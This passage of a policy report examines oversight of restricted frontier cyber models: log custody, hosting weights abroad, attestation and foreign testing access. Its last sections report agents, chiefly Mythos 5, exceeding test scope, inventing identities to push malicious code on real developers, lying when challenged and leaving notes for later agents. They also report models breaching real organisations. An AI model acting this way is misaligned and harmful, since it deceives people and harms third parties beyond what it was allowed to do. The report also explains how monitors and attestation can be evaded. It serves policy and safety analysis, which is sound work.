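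Even a complete log covers only one company's service. Anthropic acknowledged in the GTG-1002 report that it could see only the use of Claude. An attacker who uses several companies' models leaves part of the evidence with each of them, and no provider sees work done on an open-weight model. Records are also useful only until the provider deletes them. Help Net Security notes in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not argue that 30 days is the right period.

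In most of these cases, only the provider saw how the model was used. A victim can see an intruder in its network, but usually not which model helped the intruder or what the prompts were. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 names no victims and includes no technical traces that outsiders could check. Other cases have some corroboration. Other companies observed some of the same distillers on their own services, and Microsoft independently described methods used by a Russian espionage group covered in the September report.

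Anthropic also has an interest in what these cases appear to prove, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories, supports export controls and has argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its findings are detailed and partly corroborated, so this interest isn't a good reason to dismiss them. But a foreign customer that Anthropic accused of abuse would have trouble contesting the charge if Anthropic held the only full record.

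### The conflict over confidential work

A foreign ministry or bank may be unable to leave a record of its unrepaired security flaws with an American company that reports suspicious activity to the US government. A bank that does so may also be breaking rules on who can see client data.

Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can learn from its logs. The company found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Those requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that a probable affiliate of the Chinese military was analysing. Anthropic described both cases publicly. The users apparently did not know they were using an American model, but a ministry in Berlin that knowingly uses one could reasonably worry about similar exposure.

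American companies raised a milder form of this objection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated businesses accepted the reason for monitoring but wanted their own staff to review the material, because those staff already had permission to see confidential information. The banks that Anthropic names are all American. A foreign ministry has a harder problem, since it may distrust the provider's government as well as the provider.

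### Four remedies compared

**Local log custody** leaves the records with the customer. Anthropic released a public beta of such a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in late November 2026. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but they use their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software run by the cloud service looks for signs of serious misuse in occasional 15-minute scans.

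When the software finds something, it sends the customer an alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the alert contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team must look up the session in its own records. According to Metz, Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the data behind it.

Having the customer review the evidence works well when the customer is honest. A bank, for example, wants to know if a key has been stolen or an agent is attacking the wrong server. But if the customer is abusing its access, the person reviewing the evidence may be the suspect. A customer that controls the storage might also delete or withhold records, so the provider needs at least a reliable way to detect gaps in them.

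With **summaries that hide content**, the provider learns what kind of problem the software found without seeing the session. OpenAI previewed such a system, Private Safety Processing, in August. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. The records can stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines encrypted with the customer's keys, so a company can combine this remedy with local custody.

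False alarms are difficult to handle because OpenAI could not read the sessions. In the invented example, it would receive 10,094 short labels and have no way to pick out the 95 real cases. A customer suspended by mistake can appeal by sharing the relevant records, but a ministry may be unable to share them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about handling false positives. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges for this kind of design in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

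OpenAI is also testing a method that would hide prompts from the company even while the model processes them. This would better protect a ministry's prompts from leaks and curious OpenAI employees, but OpenAI would depend even more on automated checks.

**Joint review** would let a few of the provider's reviewers examine flagged sessions with the customer's staff, perhaps on the customer's premises and without taking copies. They could ask why a particular server was a target and see the permission for the test. The reviewers would still miss anything the classifiers had not flagged, and the customer could black out the most revealing parts. Joint review also gives the least confidentiality to the material the ministry most wants to protect, because a cyber classifier should flag a working exploit against the ministry's own network.

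A neutral monitor would read the flagged sessions and tell the provider only whether the customer had broken the terms. The European Union has used overseers in a comparable role to watch American searches of European bank-transfer data. The monitor would need security clearance from the customer's government, enough technical skill to recognise an attack, and independence from both sides. Serving many customers would make it a target because it would hold all their secrets, but if it served only one, it could not spot a pattern spread across several.

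| Remedy | Who reads a flagged session | What the provider can't see | When it works worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local log custody | The customer | The stored prompts and answers | The customer is the abuser |
| Summaries that hide content | The customer | Everything except the type and severity of the problem | Honest work closely resembles abuse |
| Joint review | Both, together | Sessions without a flag and anything the customer blacks out | The flagged material is itself secret |
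| Neutral monitor | The monitor | The session and possibly the monitor's reasons | The abuse spreads across customers with different monitors |

For an ordinary foreign bank, local custody with an alert to the provider seems good enough. The bank has strong reasons to investigate, and its regulator can punish it for ignoring an alert. A ministry is different because it may have an intelligence service that wants the same exploits, and there may be nobody above it willing to investigate. For a ministry, local custody should therefore come with a neutral monitor that can open the records after a serious alert or a series of smaller ones. If the ministry refuses to let anyone outside its government see the records even then, the provider would be relying on little more than the ministry's promise, and should leave the model's ordinary cyber safeguards on.

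## Running a restricted model in a foreign data centre

A foreign ministry that won't let an American company see its prompts can ask the company to run the model in the ministry's own country. The prompts then stay under local law, and perhaps in a building that the ministry guards. But this also puts the model weights in a building that the foreign state controls.

### What changes when the weights move

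If a provider moves a model from Virginia to Toronto, the service looks the same to customers in Toronto, but the weights are now stored on local drives and, while the model runs, in the memory of local chips.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and the provider can't recall it. That risk exists in the United States too, and a badly guarded data centre in Texas may be easier to rob than a well-guarded one in Norway. Running the model abroad mainly adds the risk that the host state will use its powers against the provider. Its police can seize the machines, a risk that *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) mentions, alongside cyber espionage and diversion to China, among the reasons for keeping frontier weights out of risky locations. The host state's security service can put pressure on local technicians,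 guards and their families. Its courts can order the provider's local subsidiary to keep running a service that Washington has told the company to stop, which forces the company to break one country's law or the other's.

The provider also loses a sure way to switch the model off. It can send a command to delete the weights, but the host can disconnect the servers from the network first. Even a successful deletion removes only the copies the provider knows about.

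### How the Diffusion Rule would have controlled weights

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set general conditions for running restricted models in foreign data centres. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips but also added model weights to the export control list. The aim was to have the most advanced American models stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Officials feared that such models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

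The new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold given in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt. The rule (BIS, 2025) also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Training compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model trained mainly on hacking could fall below the threshold.

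The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but exempted organisations with headquarters in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These organisations could hold weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, if the building met the security conditions. BIS would review licence applications from everyone else with a presumption of refusal.

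Where the holder was headquartered therefore mattered more than where the data centre was. An American company could have stored weights in Warsaw, but the Polish defence ministry would probably have been refused them because Poland was not on the favoured list. This made some sense as protection against a careless or hostile holder, but it did much less to prevent seizure, because a government can enter a building on its territory whoever owns it.

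The security conditions required an assessor accredited by the American government to certify each year that the site met a demanding federal standard for cloud services. The operator needed procedures against seizure of the chips and mechanisms to detect tampering. The site needed guards on patrol or an intruder alarm with a 15-minute response, and its server rooms could not have windows. Former employees of the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not enter unescorted. Model weights had to be stored on devices that held no other organisation's data.

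One condition limited how fast data could leave. The operator had to work out how much output each interface needed for its intended use and cap it at that level. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less even with the cap, that interface had to be narrow and closely reviewed.

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. An interface that can send more than about 63 kilobytes a second could release them all within six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, so it falls under the stricter requirement. A thousand people receiving answers at 200 bytes a second each use 200 kilobytes a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers would get them all out in 58 days at that rate. With 50 users, it would take more than three years. A cap on output is therefore much better protection for a ministry's small installation than for a national service,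 though it would not stop someone from carrying out a drive that holds the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in a similar way on its own systems.

In the rule's conditions for approved data centres, BIS wrote that it was not prohibiting access to hosted models through an interface, and would do so only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. Seventeen months later, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic restricted that kind of access.

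### What governs now

Two days before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule's requirements, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. But the rule remained legally in effect and Commerce had only stopped enforcing it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters of model weights that they still faced some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

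When Lutnick used an "is informed" letter to control Mythos 5 in June 2026, the regulations already required a licence for the weights of advanced closed models, but his department was ignoring that requirement. It would not have helped him much, because it did not cover hosted access.

The control on weights ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally rescinded the old one and removed entry 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds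 that this includes computing power for customers who train or provide models for such companies. If the data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals that involve only preapproved entities.

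The United States has elaborate rules for chips but, since November, no list entry for model weights, which are far easier to move. The Commerce Department could still control weights by sending another letter. It can also attach conditions to a chip licence. This gives it influence over a data centre in Abu Dhabi but little over one in Munich, which generally needs no such licence.

The Gulf agreements rely on this influence. When the United States and the Emirates agreed on a large AI campus in May 2025, Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres, and the Emirates promised stronger protections against diversion. In November 2025 Commerce approved advanced chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcements did not specify those requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they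 cover model weights as well as chips.

The American AI export programme also lacks a specific security standard for model weights. The executive order that set it up in July 2025 asks groups of companies to offer whole packages of chips, models and applications. These groups must include security measures for the models and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the June cut-off undermined the programme by giving other countries another reason to distrust American technology. He counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own.

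### Security levels and the provider's own staff

No government standard for securing weights is in force, so a provider that wants to run a restricted model abroad has to choose its own. The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research organisation. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights and sets five security levels according to the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. Level 3 adds criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work with help from national security agencies.

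A provider can use the scale to demand the same protection from a data centre in Frankfurt as from one in Virginia. Some of the measures, including the limits on outgoing data, are already in use. But the scale works best when whoever controls the building is on the provider's side. A site that could keep out Chinese hackers may not keep out the host country's government, which can use a warrant or recruit staff at the site.

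Providers can reduce that risk by having their own staff run the site. Local contractors then have no administrator passwords and never handle the drives alone, and the provider's staff can watch for unexplained cables. American cloud companies already run many of their foreign data centres this way, and some space-launch agreements let American guards control access to American equipment on foreign soil. The arrangement depends on the host state's consent, since the state can refuse visas, expel the engineers or arrest them. During a raid, the engineers could at most shut down the machines and erase the keys.

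### Encryption in use and attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Encryption in use, which vendors call confidential computing, confines the readable weights to a protected area of the hardware. Everything outside that area handles only encrypted data, so even the machine's administrator can't read the weights. The same barrier can also hide the ministry's prompts from the provider.

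The provider still has to know that the protection is on, and that nobody has replaced the software inside with a version that copies the weights or skips the classifiers. It can find out by remote attestation, in which the chip gives signed proof of what it is running:

1. The provider sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
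3. The provider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against its list of approved software.
4. If both match, the provider sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Nvidia sells AI chips with both features, and cloud companies offer them to customers who want to protect their own data. Protecting a restricted model from the state that hosts it is much harder. Both features work only if the chip's design has no serious flaw and nobody can extract its secret key, and chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand an attacker who can open the machine. TEE.fail, a 2025 paper, describes an attack that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract such keys from current Intel processors. With a stolen key, an attacker can forge the signed proof.

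A host state has physical access to the hardware and the laboratory equipment to tamper with it. For now, hardware security features such as attestation protect well against a dishonest technician or a remote hacker, but would only hinder a government laboratory. Attestation also can't establish the purpose of a prompt, because approved software will run for an unapproved user.

### Location checks and keys kept at home

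A location check uses the speed of light to show that a chip hasn't moved. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a trusted server sends a chip a random number and gets a signed reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. If a chip that should be in Abu Dhabi were in Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Abu Dhabi would take at least 60 milliseconds.

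The Diffusion Rule called for some foreign data-centre companies to explain how they would show that chips had stayed in the approved country, and gave timing the chips' replies as an example. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software to do this. The check works only if the secret key is still inside the chip. More importantly, it locates the chips rather than the model weights, so someone who has copied the weights can run them on other hardware while the original chips keep replying from the approved country.

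A provider can restrict the weights to particular chips by storing them abroad only in encrypted form and keeping the key at home. The machines must request the key whenever they start and at regular intervals, such as daily. The provider sends it only after attestation and a location check, and can end access by refusing the next request. A police raid that cuts the power yields only the encrypted weights. If the police keep the machines running, however, the key is already loaded, and the provider has to trust the software to stop when the key is due for renewal.

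Cloud companies already sell this kind of key release for customers' data, but for restricted models abroad it is still mainly a proposal. Host governments have more reason to dislike it than any other measure. If the model in Berlin needs a daily key from California, an American company, or any official who can give that company orders, can shut it off. A broken cable would also shut it off. A longer interval between keys makes the host less dependent but lets a seized model keep working for longer, so the two sides have to negotiate the interval.

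### An allied ministry's classified network

Suppose the German defence ministry wants to run a restricted cyber model on a classified network with no link to the internet, to look for flaws in weapons software that it can't show to outsiders. Models on general sale already run on such networks. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies, and Google sells a disconnected version of its cloud to governments.

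Under the Diffusion Rule, the ministry could have received the weights without an individual licence, but it would have had to let an assessor accredited in Washington certify its classified site every year. Today it is mainly up to the provider whether the ministry receives the weights, unless Commerce intervenes.

| Measure | What still works without a connection | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|
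| Building security | All of it | Independent confirmation, unless the ministry admits inspectors |
| Provider's own staff | Their work on site, if the ministry clears them | Their freedom to report what they see |
| Encryption in use | The barrier around the weights | Quick repairs when someone finds a flaw |
| Attestation | Checks by a device that the provider installs inside the network | Proof that it can verify from home |
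| Location checks | Seals and visits in place of timing | Continuous checks |
| Key kept at home | A temporary key that a courier delivers | Immediate cut-off |
| Classifiers and logs | Local blocking and recording | Sight of the logs and quick updates |

The closest substitute for a remote off switch is a physical key that expires. The provider could install a tamper-resistant device that unlocks the model for 30 days, and send a replacement by courier each month if the ministry has kept to the terms. The device needs its own clock, because the ministry could otherwise set the network's clock back to stop the key from expiring. If relations broke down the day after a delivery, the ministry would keep a working model for 29 more days, or permanently if its engineers defeated the encryption in that time.

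The device could also keep signed counts of sessions and blocked requests. These counts would contain no prompts. The ministry would have to inspect each report before it left the network, since the ministry could reasonably suspect that the report hid a message. The provider would learn how heavily the model was used and whether blocked requests had jumped, but not whether the targets were German systems or someone else's.

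Disconnection therefore weakens some protections much more than others. A sealed military network protects the weights well against criminals and foreign spies, probably better than a commercial data centre does. Protection against the ministry itself largely disappears, because the ministry controls the building and the logs and has unlimited time to work on the hardware. Having the provider's staff on site would help most, but German secrecy law could forbid them to tell their employer about misuse they noticed.

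A provider should therefore agree only if it would be willing for the German government to keep the model permanently, since expiring keys can discourage a breach but not guarantee against one. It can limit the damage from a breach by delivering an older model. A restricted model from the previous year may meet most of the ministry's needs and do little harm if it leaks, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. For the newest model, the ministry could use hosted access to examine the open-source and commercial components of its systems, and reserve the isolated copy for secret code.

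## Access for foreign government testers and outside evaluators

An outside evaluator wants to find out what other people could do with a restricted model, whereas a defence ministry wants the model for its own work. The evaluator also needs things from the provider that no customer gets.

Evaluators need an early version of the model, while the provider can still retrain it or delay its release. They also need the safeguards off, because a refusal to write an exploit does not show whether the model could have written it. For some questions, they need to see the model's reasoning too. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent in an AISI test attacked real software developers, and its actions alone would not have shown why. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, yet apparently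 concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

An evaluator therefore has access to the most dangerous form of a model when defenders are least ready for it. Someone who stole an evaluator's login would get more than any customer account provides. A government could also use its testing body to collect exploits for its spies. That is not AISI's job, but Help Net Security reports that the NCSC helped review the security design of the Zero Energy range, and the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A provider therefore has good reason to supervise a tester at least as closely as a customer, even when the model's classifiers are off for the tester.

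### The British dispute

AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, described AISI's tests as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers and said it had tested over 30 models. This arrangement served Britain well for a long time. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

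The government says little about which companies cooperate. In January, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. So outsiders may not notice when a company stops cooperating unless somebody tells the press.

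Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a *Financial Times* report, says Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, and that similar American organisations did get access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI. OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter quoted by Mint.

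On 24 September Politico broke the news that the White House had asked for American testing to come first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

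Press accounts treat the lack of a Mythos 5.1 test as Anthropic complying with this request, but the dates leave some doubt, because Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. Officials may have asked earlier in private, or Anthropic may have held the model back for its own reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to admit more partners. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

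The official described putting foreign testers behind American ones, which can have the same effect as banning them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the US government's 30-day early access under Executive Order 14409 as an exclusive preview. If the Americans use all 30 days and the company releases the model on the 31st, British testers get it on the same day as everyone else. To test before release, Britain would need either a reserved period after the American review or permission to test alongside the Americans.

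The request mattered less for models already on sale. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could presumably have opened a customer account to test these models, but the safeguards would have been on, and the testing would have come too late to influence the release.

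The American government has a fair security argument, because an unreleased model can leak from each additional organization that holds it. AISI's own July test had also gone badly wrong, though the official did not mention it. Still, giving one government institute access creates much less risk than giving it to the dozens of companies that receive a restricted model at launch. AISI's tests can also expose weaknesses that threaten American users, so delaying them harms American security too.

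The request lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Narayan publicly confirmed the reversal for the British side in a speech the next day. He had lobbied for the change, according to the *Telegraph*, as cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

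OpenAI has continued to give AISI access so far. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as OpenAI confirms in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, and published its results about two weeks after the model went on sale. Neither Anthropic nor AISI appears to have confirmed similar access to Anthropic's newer models. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI plans to run the Zero Energy test on other companies' models, so its next results may show whether Anthropic has restored AISI's access.

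In April 2024, AISI announced that the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Despite this agreement, the White House later asked companies to hold their models back, and Britain regained its access by lobbying.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In the United States, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, also depends on developers' consent, but it has agreements with more of them. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers give it model versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

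The public descriptions of these agreements leave unclear who decides whether to publish a result. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that they had tested before release. But the government can keep the results of classified tests secret even if the developer wants to publish them.

CAISI, unlike AISI, belongs to the department that imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, so a developer that shows CAISI a weakness may be giving evidence to its regulator. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing if disclosures can trigger enforcement. It recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer, and that Commerce impose restrictions only after a written CAISI finding. The second proposal would protect companies from restrictions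 based on rumour, but it would make each voluntary disclosure more consequential. The two proposals therefore work only if adopted together, with some duty to submit to review. A War on the Rocks article goes further and calls for the kind of mandatory body that the June order disclaims.

### The European Union's right to demand access

The European Commission can demand access without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, broadly those of the most capable models. The Commission may ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request must give reasons and a deadline. A provider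 that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to fine these providers began only on 2 August 2026, so it is largely untested. The Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. A model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, is therefore probably not covered. The Commission can demand access to a model that Europeans already use, but not the early access that AISI gets by asking. Article 92 also does not mention access to a version with the safeguards off. The Commission could argue that such access counts as "appropriate technical means", but a provider might well dispute that.

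A provider could also face contradictory orders. If the Commission had demanded access to Fable 5 in mid-June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply. The American restrictions ended a month before European fines became possible, but the conflict could return if the Commerce Department sent another letter.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, comes closer to early testing. Providers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories of its safety chapter, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. They also promise some evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards,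 and agree not to sue those who follow the rules. Evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality. But the provider normally chooses the evaluators, who have no right of their own to demand access to a particular model.

| Tester | Does the provider owe access? | Access before release | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No, it grants access voluntarily | Yes, if the company agrees | AISI publishes its own findings, but the government won't list who gave access |
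| CAISI | No, five companies grant it by agreement | Yes | Unclear, and classified results can stay secret |
| European Commission, Article 92 | Yes, for models on the EU market | Generally no | The Commission, without trade secrets and other confidential material |
| Evaluators under the Code of Practice | Signatories promise it, with exceptions | Yes, for evaluators the provider chooses | The evaluator, within her confidentiality terms |

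AISI has weaker rights than the Commission but has had earlier and deeper access. Companies seem to value its skill and discretion, and they might be more guarded if faced with a demand backed by fines. But voluntary access fails when a company or its government has something to hide, which is when outsiders most need the test results.

### What went wrong during tests

In July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, according to its *Incident Report*. The providers' cyber classifiers were off, and the models had open access to the internet. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

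The behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about one in five), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The counts exaggerate how widespread it was, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It had mistaken two developers who were not part of the exercise for targets, according to iTnews. It invented identities, including a supposedly independent reviewer, to press a maintainer to accept the code. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, swapped in a new version and claimed to have corrected an honest mistake. The maintainer rejected the code.

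In another run, an agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the run with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less elaborate, the agent registered accounts with six internet services and exposed a malicious server to the public internet. The server did no harm because it ran on a port that ordinary systems would never contact.

AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases it was narrowly avoided because of alert people rather than technical barriers. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody at AISI noticed until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

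AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going outside its scope as the only way to solve the task. This explains part of the behaviour, but agents also went outside their scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Private evaluators had similar trouble. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests going back to April. The tests involved Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. At AISI the internet connection was deliberate, but these tests were misconfigured, so a written isolation policy would not have been enough without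 a check that the isolation worked.

Providers' own staff had no better record. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), from a committee chair to Narayan, describes how OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. These incidents are a reason to supervise everyone who runs a powerful model without safeguards, rather than to trust American testers and exclude British ones.

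### Conditions for safer tests

The most obvious condition is isolation from the internet. An agent that needs tools can fetch them from an internal copy of approved software, without access to GitHub or strangers' email. Isolation makes a test somewhat less realistic, because real attackers have internet access, but a simulated internet can restore some of the realism. AISI promised fine-grained network controls in its cyber ranges and said that testers would have to justify internet access each time. It appears to have kept the second promise, since Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, says that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

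Testers also need a list of authorised targets, and the network has to enforce it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Such an instruction would be easy to add and might help, but the agent in the worst incident apparently believed that the developers were part of its exercise, so it could have broken a rule against attacking outsiders without realising it. A firewall that allows traffic only to listed addresses does not depend on what the model believes. AISI now says that evaluators should assume a capable model may exceed its remit and should limit the possible damage in advance. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

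Live supervision would have shortened the July episode from days to minutes. AISI said it was introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action while a test runs, and iTnews reports that it is still being built. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for behaviour it may have missed.

The provider could also help supervise the test. It has to stop its classifiers from blocking attacks during the test, but it could leave them running as alarms. Because everything in a cyber test looks like an attack, an alarm would be useless unless it had a list of authorised targets and sounded only when the agent approached something else. A foreign government that does not want the provider to watch its tests could run the alarm itself and agree to report every alert.

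A duty to report should cover both the tester and the provider. AISI told GitHub, contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, apparently without any obligation to do so. Others might not be so open. In her letter of 4 September, the committee chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Trump administration's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. These rules are aimed at developers, so an access agreement should also require the evaluator to report any contact with a real system within a set number of hours.

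No one seems to have addressed liability. If the malicious code had spread, its victims could have blamed AISI for the open connection, Anthropic for the model, or both. An American victim would struggle to sue the British government in an American court. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed the claim of a man in Maryland whose computer Ethiopia had allegedly infected with spyware, because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. The changes AISI announced do not include compensation. The simplest solution would be for the tester to pay for harm caused by its network or its instructions, and for the provider to pay if it concealed a known danger in the model. A small non-profit evaluator could not bear that risk without insurance, so a strict rule might leave testing to governments and large firms.

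AISI also planned to have METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, review the incident independently. Independent review should be a standard term of access, because a tester that investigates its own accident has the same conflict of interest as a provider that evaluates its own model.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In most of these tests, the evaluator has access to a model for a few days. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company continuously. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

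Embedding an evaluator at the provider would solve some of the problems of access from abroad. The model stays on the provider's machines, and the evaluator can examine its internals and watch it during training, when the provider can still change course. But she depends on the provider for her desk, login and perhaps salary. The arrangement is most useful if someone other than the company appoints her and if she may publish, or at least tell a regulator, without the company's consent. A foreign evaluator could also lose her access overnight if Commerce sent another letter like the one of 12 June.

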